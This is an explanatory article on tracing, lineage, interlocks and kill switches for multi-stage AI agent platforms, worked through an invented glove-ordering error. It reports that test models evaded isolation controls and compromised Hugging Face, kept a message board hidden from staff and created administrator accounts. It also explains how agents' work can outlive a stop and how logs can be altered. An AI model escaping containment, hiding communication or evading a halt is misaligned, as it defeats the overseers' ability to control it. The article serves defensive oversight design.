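# Tracing, safety interlocks and kill switches on a multi-stage AI platform

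## Stages, interlocks and kill switches

An AI platform is the set of computer systems an organisation uses to gather data and to train, test, release and run models. Separate teams often own these stages, and a mistake in an early one can surface much later, in something an agent does. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools such as e-mail, databases or payment systems. To deal with such mistakes, engineers can trace an action back to the data and code behind it, install interlocks that block work unless set conditions hold, and build a kill switch that halts a running system on command. All three are old ideas in other industries. They became urgent for AI in July 2026 when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under internal test got around the controls isolating them from the internet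 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### An example platform

The running example is an invented company that buys supplies for a group of hospitals. It keeps its records in a shared data store, and a training cluster fits models to them. Test programs then score the new models in an evaluation sandbox, a set of machines with no route to the outside world. Versions that pass enter the model registry (the catalogue of approved models) and then go to the serving fleet (the machines that answer requests). The last stage is the agents, which call the serving fleet and hold credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) for outside tools: suppliers' ordering sites, a courier's booking system and the company's bank.

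The platform's stages are data ingestion, training, evaluation, release, serving and agent tool use. The control plane is the set of services that configure, schedule and authorise this work but don't carry it out, such as the job scheduler and the service that issues credentials.

In March the company loads a file containing a year of stock records. One warehouse counted its gloves singly, while the others counted boxes of a hundred, and nothing at ingestion checks the units. The training cluster builds a demand-forecasting model from the file, and the model's forecasts for that warehouse are about a hundred times too high. The evaluation sandbox scores the model against held-back rows of the same file, so the forecasts look accurate. The registry accepts the version and the serving fleet loads it. In May the ordering agent requests a forecast, receives one that shows a severe shortage,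 and orders two million gloves.

Connecting that order to the March file requires two kinds of record, a trace and lineage. A trace records the path of one request through every component, here from the agent's call to the serving fleet, to the forecast that came back, to the order at the supplier's site. Lineage records which data, code and earlier models a model or output came from. Here it links the model version to a training run, and that run to the file.

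### Two kinds of interlock

An interlock prevents a step from starting unless set conditions hold, or stops the step when they no longer hold. Process engineers have separate words for these two functions.

LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits*, a textbook chapter on relay control, describes the burners of a large furnace. Before they can light, switches must confirm the fuel pressure, the air flow, the position of the exhaust damper, the access door and so on. Engineers wire the contacts in series, so that a single unsafe reading breaks the circuit. Each condition is a permissive: it withholds permission to start. The other job is the trip, which stops something already running. Inst Tools, a site for instrumentation engineers, shows both on one pump. The permissive keeps the pump from starting until its suction valve is open, and the trip stops the running pump if that valve closes.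 If the valve then reopens, the pump stays off until an operator resets it. (Usage varies. LibreTexts reserves "interlock" for a circuit that prevents two incompatible actions, such as driving a motor forwards and backwards at once. Here the word covers permissives and trips alike.)

On the example platform, a permissive at ingestion would hold back the March file until a program had compared its units with the previous year's. A trip at the agent stage would stop the ordering agent once the day's orders passed a set sum. As with the pump, the agent ought to stay off until somebody has found out why the trip occurred. The spending trip needs no information about units or gloves, so it can catch errors that nobody thought to check for, but only after some of the money has been spent.

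An interlock covers only the actions its builders connected it to, which in agent software can be fewer than an operator expects. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. Five offer an approval gate that pauses the agent until a human approves a sensitive action. In all five, if the agent had planned another action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, and clicking "reject" afterwards came too late to prevent it. On the example platform, an order could already be on its way to the supplier while a manager was still deciding whether to approve the deposit.

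### The kill switch and the emergency stop

A kill switch halts a running system on command, whatever the system is doing. A trip fires when a measured condition fails, whereas a kill switch fires when a person or a monitoring program determines that the system must stop, possibly for a reason nobody had written down as a condition. TechTarget, a technology publisher, compares it to the emergency-stop button beside factory machines, but adds that for an AI agent the switch must sit outside the agent's own reasoning loop, or the agent may ignore or disable it.

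A factory stop button doesn't have to cut the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for robot arms. The standard does not cover software agents, so the last column below is only an analogy.

| Category | On a machine | For the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
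| 0 | Power goes off immediately; the stop is uncontrolled | Kill the process in mid-step |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Let the agent complete or cancel the current order, then kill the process and withdraw its credentials |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | Pause the agent with its memory and credentials intact |

The stop category a machine needs depends on a risk assessment, as Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, machine builders may use categories 0 and 1 to shut down in the event of danger, but not category 2, which is for changes of operating mode. TechTarget's list of AI kill switches includes a "session quarantine", which suspends a problematic thread without crashing the agent. This is probably the right response to a small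 fault, but it closely resembles category 2. If the pause leaves the agent's credentials active, a machine builder would not accept it as an emergency stop.

The choice between categories depends on the safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. The safe state is not always "off". According to the *Glossary of terms* from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, a facility is in a stable, safe state once the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, heat removal is adequate and continuing radioactive releases are limited, so cooling must continue after the reactor stops. The safe state is easy to identify for the training cluster, because switching it off loses only some hours of computation. It is harder to identify for an agent that has paid a deposit but not yet booked the delivery. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk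 systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state, but that such provisions rarely specify what counts as one.

The scope of a halt can be a request, a session, an agent, a model version, a type of workload or the whole platform. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Salesforce sells an Agent Kill Switch that lets the operator choose between a single request, a session, an agent and an entire company account. An operator can only use the scopes that the builders provided. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

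### Three meanings of stopping

An agent's danger comes mostly from what it has started elsewhere, and much of that can continue without further computation by the agent. Cutting the power makes a saw safe because the danger is in the moving blade, but it may not stop what an agent has started. "Stopping" an agent can therefore mean ending its computation, removing its access, or undoing its effects, and an engineer can do any one of these without the others.

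Suppose someone notices the gloves at noon and an engineer kills the ordering agent's process. By then the agent has queued forty more orders for release that evening. It has started a child agent to arrange lorries and given it a token for the courier's site. It has also made a reservation that the supplier will turn into a firm order at midnight. None of this depends on the killed process. A different program empties the queue, the child agent runs on another machine, and the courier token stays valid until it expires.

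Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call such things carriers: tasks, credentials, queue entries, timers, reservations, anything that can preserve or exercise authority after the program that created it has gone. They examine the usual signs that a stop has worked and find a gap behind each:

- Process exit establishes that one process ended. Authority may already have escaped into queues, child tasks and tokens.
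- An acknowledged cancellation establishes that the receiving system accepted or attempted it. The underlying work may still complete.
- A revoked token is dead at the service that issued it. Tokens derived from it may survive, and so may jobs that an outside system has already accepted.

They also reproduced the problem in a small test suite with no real outside providers. A job scheduled before the stop still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew the authority at its source. It did not take effect when the system receiving the job also had a "fence", which rejects anything arriving under the old authority.

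Khan's tests gave similar results on commercially used software. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one set-up in which a tool's action took effect after the caller had received notice of cancellation. The outcome depended on details that an operator would have no reason to know. In Python, the same tool stopped cleanly when written as one kind of function but kept going when it ran in a separate thread. Timeout handling also varied. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had gone through, whereas OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected at the outset a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt. Khan wrote these programs to establish that the failure exists. Thirteen public incident reports confirm that users encounter cancellation failures, but how often is unknown.

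Removing access therefore has to extend everywhere that authority was delegated. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats revocation as a legal kill switch that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those held by sub-agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), however, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which deletes its identity and entitlements. It warns that a compromised agent that has only lost its session may keep its registration and trust relationships and so remain a dormant threat.

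A shutdown can also remove too much. In Zhu and Wang's example, the same worker program books lorries for gloves and, under a separate authorisation, for blood products. Shutting off everything the ordering agent ever touched would stop the blood deliveries as well. They propose cutting only the work that rests on the withdrawn authority and reporting the result as "indeterminate" wherever evidence is missing, without counting a timeout as success.

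Undoing completed actions is a separate task, which Zhu and Wang exclude from their method's guarantees. The company can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, but it cannot unsend an e-mail. A hasty halt may also destroy what is needed to undo the actions. To cancel the forty orders, somebody must log in to the supplier's site, perhaps with credentials the halt has just revoked, and must have the trace to know which orders to cancel. Meanwhile, the faulty model version is still in the registry, where another agent can call it.

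### How a halt fails

In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand divide the failures of industrial safety systems into failures on demand, where the system does not halt the process when it should, and spurious trips, where it halts the process when nothing is wrong.

A stop button depends on people pressing it when they should and only then. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of a Boston-area escalator in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed. The stop button was beside them, marked as the law requires, but none of them pressed it, and he died ten days later. Anyone can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can itself throw riders.

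Making a safety system less likely to fail in an emergency tends to make it more likely to trip by mistake, and vice versa. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so if one sticks in an emergency, the other still works. But either can also close by mistake, so adding the second valve makes a false shutdown more likely. Requiring both devices to agree reverses the trade-off. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, one faulty contact in a shutdown circuit then no longer causes a nuisance trip, but the circuit is more likely to fail when needed. The same choice would arise with two programs monitoring the ordering agent. The trade-off concerns how to arrange monitors of a given quality, and better monitors could reduce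 both kinds of failure.

Spurious trips can make a system less safe, although the general industrial standard IEC 61508 classes them as "safe" failures. Ye points out that operators who see frequent false trips stop trusting the safeguard and bypass it, sometimes permanently, and that each restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a false activation can be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates in a moving car. At a hospital supplier, an agent that halts every other day leads to missing stock.

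A few more terms describe why halts fail. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats the safety function or stops the service. If only one service on the example platform can revoke credentials, and that service is down, nobody can revoke anything. A common-cause failure is a single cause that disables several supposedly separate protections. The March file did this, since evaluation should have caught what ingestion missed, but the sandbox took its test rows from the same file. Running the evaluation twice would have added redundancy without helping. A test against suppliers' invoices would have helped, because it would have added what ONR calls diversity, meaning protections with different attributes.

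When a control itself breaks, a fail-closed design blocks the work and a fail-open design lets it continue. The furnace circuit fails closed because a snapped wire has the same effect as an unsafe reading, although electricians would call the broken circuit "open". A kill switch that reaches its agent over a network can easily fail open. TechTarget points out that a network fault may block the command and leave the malfunctioning agent running. The command can instead be sent out-of-band, through a channel that does not depend on the system being controlled. The agent can also be given a lease, a permission to run that expires unless something renews it, so the agent eventually stops if no renewal arrives.

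There are three main views on how to assemble these parts. The first is that a platform needs one central stop with the authority and reach to halt everything. The second is that every stage needs its own interlock, so that safety never depends on a single command arriving in time. The third is that a central stop is itself a hazard, because someone could use it to halt the whole platform by mistake or maliciously.

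## Tracing an action back through the platform

The identity recorded on each piece of work limits how selectively an operator can halt it. If each of the forty queued orders carries the ordering agent's identifier, an operator can cancel those forty and leave the rest of the queue alone, but if they carry only the company's name, the operator must cancel everything in the queue or nothing. The same limitation led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users in June 2026.

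All three views depend on tracing, though for different purposes. An operator with one central stop needs it to check that everything has stopped. An interlock that caps an agent's daily spending needs it to count the orders placed by that agent's child agents too. People who consider a central halt dangerous prefer small halts, which need the most detailed records.

### Following one request

Tracing starts with the first request. Suppose a nightly job tells the ordering agent to restock the warehouses. The software that starts the job generates a long random number, the trace identifier. Every later step writes a span, which is a record of one operation: when it started and ended, whether it succeeded, its own identifier, and the identifier of the step that called it. All the spans carry the same trace identifier, so a program can later collect them from many machines and arrange them in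 a tree:

```
invoke_agent ordering-agent
├── chat planning-model
├── execute_tool get-forecast
│   └── forecast, version 7      (serving fleet)
└── execute_tool place-order     (returns order number 5512)
```

Each component has to pass the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the next one, a step called context propagation. Web services send both identifiers in a header named traceparent, whose format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. A second header, baggage, can carry other labels, such as an order number.

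A program that posts a job to a queue may exit before another program picks the job up, so it must write the context into the message itself. Similarly, an agent that starts a child agent must pass on the context along with the instructions. The child then records its spans beneath the parent's, so the lorry bookings appear on the same tree as the gloves.

Software from different makers can contribute to one tree only if it follows the same naming rules. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, publishes naming rules for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source and the model.

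These conventions are still unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026), a November paper on calculating the AI cost of each business transaction, still lists their status as "Development". Field names may change again, and a query written next year could then miss this year's spans, so a platform that adopts the conventions now should store their version number with every record.

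Optional fields are a bigger problem for halting an agent than changing names are. Before the move, the agent conventions required only the operation and the provider in every case. The agent's identifier and version were required only "when available", so a trace could follow the rules without identifying the agent. A company that wants to be able to halt one agent has to make those fields mandatory on its own platform.

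Traces also used to break where agents call tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes how the agent and the tool server produced separate, unconnected traces. The remedy is to put traceparent in a metadata field of every MCP message. Some software already did this, and the MCP version of 28 July 2026 documents the practice. According to the proposal behind the change, traces would break again if software makers chose different names for the field.

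The same version of MCP passes trace context in a standard way, but Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out that the new headers do not carry the caller's identity, whether the call should be allowed, or any record that it happened. A trace identifier does not prove who acted either, because any program that has seen one can copy it onto unrelated work.

### From the trace to the training data

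On the example platform, the trace goes back to version 7 of the forecasting model, and lineage covers everything earlier. A single field, the name of the model that actually answered, links the two.

Programs usually request a model by a general name and let the serving fleet choose the version. Greptime gives the example of a request for gpt-4o answered by gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two names. The ordering agent likewise requests "forecast" and gets an answer from version 7. If its span held only "forecast", an engineer investigating in June would find whichever version had that name in June, which might not be version 7.

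*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence behind agents' actions, builds on OpenTelemetry and an older W3C standard, PROV. The survey lists PROV's relations as usage, generation, derivation, revision and invalidation. In these terms, a training run used the March file and generated a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, and version 7 derives from that checkpoint. Invalidation is useful for halts because once the March file is marked invalid, every later query can stop there. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes PROV-AGENT, an extension that adds agent-centred entities for tracing scientific workflows.

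File names make poor identifiers because people reuse them. A content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file, is better because it changes whenever the file does. But if an analyst deletes one blank row from the March file and saves it, the copy has a new hash even though it still contains the faulty glove counts. The analyst's software must therefore record that the new file derives from the old one.

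For training, the job scheduler can record the code version and the hashes of the datasets and resulting checkpoints, then sign the record with a cryptographic key that the training job does not hold. The signature shows that the record came from the scheduler and that nobody has altered it since. The record could still be incomplete, because a training script could download an extra file halfway through, so the data store should keep its own list of what each job read.

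The agent needs an identity of the same kind. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the model it calls, so its version number should change whenever any of them does. Each running copy also needs its own identifier, and a child agent's record must name its parent. Acharya proposes making this chain verifiable with signed tokens. The system issues a token at the start of a transaction, and each delegation adds a child token that contains a hash of the parent token. An auditor can then check the chain with public keys, without trusting whoever keeps the records.

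The table below lists the minimum that each stage must record for a query to pass through it. The rows for serving and tool use adapt fields from OpenTelemetry's conventions and Acharya's ledger. The training row follows the appliedAI Institute, whose engineering guidance on the EU AI Act recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. The other rows list the records that the glove case would have needed.

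| Stage | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Content hash; source; time; identity of the loading job; hashes of any files it derives from |
| Training | Run identifier; code version; hashes of all datasets; parent models; hashes of checkpoints; scheduler's signature |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint hash; hash and origin of the test data; test program's version; scores |
| Release | Model version; checkpoint hash; evaluation record; who approved it |
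| Serving | Trace and span identifiers; exact version that answered; calling agent; whether the answer came from a cache, and which version produced it |
| Agent tool use | Trace and span identifiers; agent, its version and its parent; person or job it acts for; credential used (its identifier, never the secret); action and result; outside reference, such as an order number |

The list includes the origin of the test data because of the March file. With that field, the registry could have automatically refused version 7 because its training and test rows came from the same file.

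### The glove order in both directions

In May the supplier telephones to ask whether the company really wants two million gloves. An engineer starts from the order number and works backwards:

1. The tool-use record for order 5512 contains the trace identifier, the ordering agent's version and the credential it used.
2. The trace leads to the forecast request that came just before the order. According to the serving record, version 7 answered it.
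3. The registry entry for version 7 contains a checkpoint hash, and the same hash appears among the outputs of one training run.
4. That run's signed record lists three datasets: the March stock file, a supplier's price list and a calendar of public holidays.

The lineage query leaves the engineer with three possible causes. To choose between them, the engineer looks at the forecasts, finds that only one warehouse's figures are absurd, and compares that warehouse's rows in the March file with the previous year's. The query has saved the engineer from searching the whole data store, but somebody still has to recognise that the units are wrong.

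The engineer then works forwards from the hash of the March file to find everything else it has touched.

| Link | What the query finds | What to halt |
|---|---|---|
| File to derived files | The sandbox's test rows; a tidied copy with a different hash | Use of all three files in new training runs |
| Files to training runs | The run behind version 7; a later run that used the tidied copy | Any run still in progress |
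| Runs to models | Version 7; a compressed copy of it for warehouse tablets; a model that plans storage space | Release and loading of these models |
| Models to running copies | Nine serving machines with version 7 in memory; tablets; a cache of last night's forecasts | The loaded copies and the cache |
| Copies to agents | The ordering agent; a delivery-planning agent that reads the same forecasts | Both agents |
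| Agents to unfinished work | Forty queued orders; the child agent; its courier token; the midnight reservation | Each item, at the system that holds it |

The operator needs the entire list of affected components. Withdrawing version 7 from the registry would not remove it from the nine machines that have already loaded it. Even if the operator unloaded it from those machines, the delivery-planning agent could go on reading last night's figures from the cache.

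The list covers everything exposed to the March file, including anything the error didn't harm. The storage-space model, for example, may have used only the columns for box dimensions, which had no errors. An operator might immediately halt anything that spends money but keep the storage-space model running while somebody tests it. Lineage cannot settle that choice, because it records that a run used a file but not which parts of the file mattered.

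The list also goes out of date quickly. While the engineer reads it, a tenth serving machine may start up and load version 7. It is safer to block new uses of the file and its models first, then run the query and halt what it finds, repeating those last two steps until the query returns nothing new.

### Where the trail breaks

Both queries assumed that every record existed and was true. Several ordinary engineering decisions can make that assumption false.

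**Sampling.** Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the software keeps 1% and decides at random when a request begins, there is a 99% chance that the glove order's trace is gone. Sampling harms the forward query less, because that query needs only one surviving trace from each agent that used version 7, but it can still miss agents that rarely called the model. An agent that called the model 300 times has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that called it ten times has a chance of about 10%.

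The software can instead wait until a request has finished and keep its trace if it contains errors. That would not have kept this trace, since every step of the glove order succeeded. It also means holding all the spans until the end, which for an agent may be days later. A better rule is to keep every trace in which an agent can spend money or change an outside system. OpenTelemetry asks software to supply certain fields when a span begins so that a sampler can use them. Its list for the agent-creation span includes the operation, provider, model and server but not the agent's identifier, so a company that wants to keep every trace from one agent would have to add it.

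Full capture needs less storage if it leaves out the text of prompts and answers. A row with only identifiers, versions and times might take 500 bytes, so ten million calls a day would produce about 5 gigabytes. The collection software also uses resources and can cause serious failures, as when a telemetry rollout caused an OpenAI outage in December 2024.

Restricting full capture to high-risk work also depends on knowing which work is high-risk. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Its agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping a close watch on agents' logs and traces is "101 of agent monitoring". Storing a bare record takes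 far fewer resources than close monitoring, and an investigator can query the record later even if nobody read it at the time. It seems sensible to store the bare record for all agents, including those under test, and to reserve close monitoring for the work that looks most dangerous.

If the ordering agent and the delivery-planning agent log in to the supplier's site with the same password, the supplier's records can't show which one acted, and revoking the password stops both. (The July 2026 OpenAI incident also involved a shared credential.) Giving every agent its own identity solves this, but it means issuing, renewing and withdrawing far more credentials, some of them for child agents that exist for only a few minutes. If a supplier allows only one account per customer, a gateway, a program through which all the agents' calls must pass, can hold the password and record which agent used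 it. However, if the gateway fails, no agent can place orders.

**Lost context.** An older program may drop the trace identifier when it puts a job on a queue. The queue can reject messages without one, but this blocks legitimate work until somebody updates the program. Outside companies may never return the identifier. Acharya therefore sets out fallbacks. If the trace context and the protocol's metadata are both missing, the system matches records by business keys such as order numbers. If that fails, it estimates a match from timing, agent identity and similar clues, and records its confidence. If the confidence is below a set threshold, it does not assign the record to any transaction.

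In Acharya's simulation, these fallbacks still assigned more than 99% of costs to transactions when no trace context survived. The data were synthetic, and Acharya notes that the quality of the two weaker kinds of matching depends on the workload and was not benchmarked. The simulation also addressed accounting, where a few wrong matches slightly distort a total, whereas a wrong match in a halt may stop the blood deliveries. An operator could let the system halt work automatically when the identifiers match exactly, and require a person to approve any halt based on an estimated match.

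An agent with administrator rights on its own machine may be able to alter the logs there, and so may an intruder who takes over the agent. The usual remedy is to keep the logs in append-only storage under a separate account, where the agent's credential can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. Someone outside the platform should hold a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise an intruder who gained control of the store could rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

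A permanent record also keeps anything logged by mistake, such as a password or a patient's name. Prompts and answers are especially likely to contain such details, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave them out by default. Greptime reports that, for sensitive production systems, the conventions recommend storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The company can then delete the text and still keep the record that the call took place.

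Append-only storage also preserves false entries. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that an agent's trace contains what the agent's software reported, which may differ from what the machine did. A report of a shell command does not prove that the command ran, and a tool may open files that never appear in the trace. Their system records processes, files and network connections at the operating-system level and keeps these records separate from the agent's account. It links a reported command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate, because Wong and Chen argue that blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than leaving the command unlinked.

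Wong and Chen's tests exposed a flaw in that rule. When ExecWeave had failed to observe the true process, a single wrong candidate could remain, and the system linked to it. Observation also slowed programs down, with median increases in running time of 62% to 409% across three workloads on Linux. These figures apply to a collector built to run on several operating systems, and a more specialised one might cause less delay. Even so, few companies would accept such a slowdown on every machine.

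An easier check is to compare the platform's records with those other parties already keep, such as the supplier's list of orders or the bank's list of payments. Acharya uses model providers' invoices in the same way. If a provider bills for more calls than the platform recorded, some calls went around the gateway. In the simulation, this comparison estimated the hidden spending to within 0.24 percentage points. Invoices can reveal a gap in the tracing, but they may arrive weeks later, so they are of little use during an emergency. They also cover only models that somebody bills for.

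**Derived models.** The compressed copy of version 7 has a different hash from version 7, so blocking the original's hash does not block the copy. A small model that another team trains on version 7's forecasts is harder to trace. It inherits the error, but its training job never opened the March file, so a query will find the model only if its training record lists version 7 as a parent.

The registry can reject any model whose record does not list its parents, including any models whose outputs it was trained on. This requirement creates work for every team and does not cover copies that have left the platform. It can also make a halt very broad, because if most of a company's models derive from one base model, halting that model and all its descendants would stop most of the platform. To halt fewer models, operators need a quick test for whether a descendant has inherited the fault, but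 for many faults no such test will exist when the halt begins.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system in use.

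Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for everything else. The article does not mention trace identifiers, content hashes or protection against tampering. A provider could probably satisfy its wording with logs that would not support the forward query.

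The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

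Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That would have been long enough for the glove order, since the file arrived in March and the order went out in May. It would be too short for a fault discovered after a year, because the company would need the older logs to find out which past orders were wrong. Lineage records should be kept for as long as any model derived from the data is in use.

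The ordering agent itself probably falls outside the high-risk categories, because Annex III does not cover buying gloves. If so, Article 12 would not require the hospital supplier to keep any of these records.

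## The case for one central stop

The forward query from the March file gave the engineer a long list of things to halt, from nine serving machines to a midnight reservation. At least six systems hold those items, and each has its own controls and administrators. People who favour a central stop think nobody can reliably work through such a list in an emergency while the agents keep ordering. They want one authorised command that reaches everything and reports whether it worked.

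They also want one person to be responsible for giving that command. If halting an agent requires the scheduler, serving and security teams to act, each can reasonably wait for another to go first. The riders who passed the stop button on the Boston escalator had no particular duty to press it, whereas a duty officer in charge of a central stop would have that duty.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, includes arguments from several supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument. He compares the ability to stop an AI agent to brakes, which let cars go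 fast, and says developers who have it will win customers in higher-stakes markets. That seems plausible for a company that supplies hospitals, though Beall gives no figures.

### How one command reaches everything

Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A central stop is therefore one command that many separate programs carry out, and it depends on an up-to-date list of what is running.

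A halt needs a live inventory of every running job, agent and loaded model as well as a trace, because a trace describes what has already happened. Each inventory entry gives the item's identifier, its parent, the model version it uses, the machine it runs on and the credentials it holds. To keep the inventory complete, the scheduler writes the entry before it starts the work, and the credential service refuses to issue credentials to anything without an entry. Running programs report in every few seconds. If one stops reporting, the inventory should mark it "unknown" and keep the entry, because it may still be placing orders.

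Even a careful inventory can miss things that agents create for themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents under test created administrator accounts on Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages. Ending the test runs did not remove those accounts. Responders began stopping the runs on the afternoon of 19 July, but did not delete an administrator account created that day until more than seven hours later. An operator should therefore compare the inventory with records that the agents' own software does not write, such as the cloud provider's bill or each server's list of accounts.

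The operator then issues a halt order. For the gloves it might look like this:

```
halt order   192
scope        model "forecast", version 7, and all models derived from it
             agents that called any of them since 1 March
action       block new work; finish or cancel the current step; then stop
except       blood-products deliveries
issued by    duty officer, 12:04
ends         only by a signed release order
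```

The order goes to the enforcement points, which are the components that can refuse or stop work. Each has a different role and reports different information.

| Enforcement point | What it does | What it reports back |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Refuses new jobs within the scope and ends running ones | Jobs ended; jobs still running |
| Serving fleet | Unloads version 7 and clears the cached forecasts | The versions now in memory on each machine |
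| Credential service | Issues no new credentials to the agents and revokes the old ones | Credentials revoked; outside services that have not answered |
| Queue | Holds the agents' messages without deleting them | Messages held; messages already delivered |
| Tool gateway | Rejects calls from the agents and their child agents | The last call it let through |

The central service should send the stop order to every point immediately, and every point should also check the current list of halts before it starts anything new. The check catches any serving machine that was still starting up when the order went out. Orders also need serial numbers, so that a delayed "run" message from 12:03 cannot cancel the "stop" from 12:04.

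A simple design is most likely to mislead the operator when it confirms a halt. A reply of "order received" means only that a message arrived, and Zhu and Wang found that work can keep running even after a cancellation is acknowledged. A useful reply describes the state after the halt. If eight serving machines report that version 7 is gone and the ninth does not answer, the console should show eight stopped and one unknown. The duty officer can then cut the ninth machine off from the network.

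The halt must also latch, meaning that it stays in force until a person clears it, as the pump's trip did. Latching matters more in software because job schedulers commonly restart any process that dies. Without a latch, the scheduler could treat the kill as a crash and restart the agent within seconds. The latch must be in storage that survives a reboot, outside the agent's machine.

Finally, the right to stop and the right to restart should belong to different people. Many people can safely hold the right to order a small stop, because a mistaken one usually wastes some hours of work. A mistaken restart brings back the original danger, and the team whose project is idle has a motive to hurry. OpenAI's July timeline includes a restart that went wrong. The company took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server the next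 day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through a separate flaw in the same software.

A second approver might not have prevented this. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board. An approver with the same information could easily have agreed to restart. Separate rights help most if the release order must state what caused the incident and what has changed since.

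### Choosing how much to stop

A central stop can halt a single piece of work, the whole platform, or anything in between, provided that the inventory records enough to tell one piece of work from another. This flexibility matters because a stop that could only halt the whole platform would rarely be worth using.

| Scope | What stops on the example platform | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One forecast or one order | The agent's next request |
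| Session | Last night's whole restocking job | The agent's other jobs |
| Agent | The ordering agent, its child agent and its queued orders | The delivery-planning agent, still reading the faulty forecasts |
| Model version | Version 7 and its copies | Agents, using an older version or no forecasts |
| Type of workload | Every agent that can spend money | Training, evaluation and internal reports |
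| Whole platform | All work, including blood deliveries | The halt service and the logs |

Axios reports that Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch offers several of these scopes and works by blocking the credentials an agent needs. It also reports Salesforce's claim that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

An order also has to specify how severe the halt is. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing agents, describes a "containment ladder" from IBM. The ladder starts by limiting how often an agent can call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. An operator could apply the mildest of these measures to the whole platform or the harshest to a single agent.

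At noon on the day of the glove order, nobody knows whether the fault lies in the agent, the model or the data. A supporter of central stops would probably halt every agent that can spend money, then release them group by group as the engineers rule out causes. Stopping only one agent at first does less damage if the fault lies in that agent, but otherwise the delivery-planning agent goes on booking lorries for gloves that nobody needs. Stopping all the spending agents first is reasonable only if the company has decided in advance which services must never stop without a substitute, such as the blood deliveries, because the duty officer will not have time to work that out.

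### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would legally require the largest AI companies to adopt parts of this design. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

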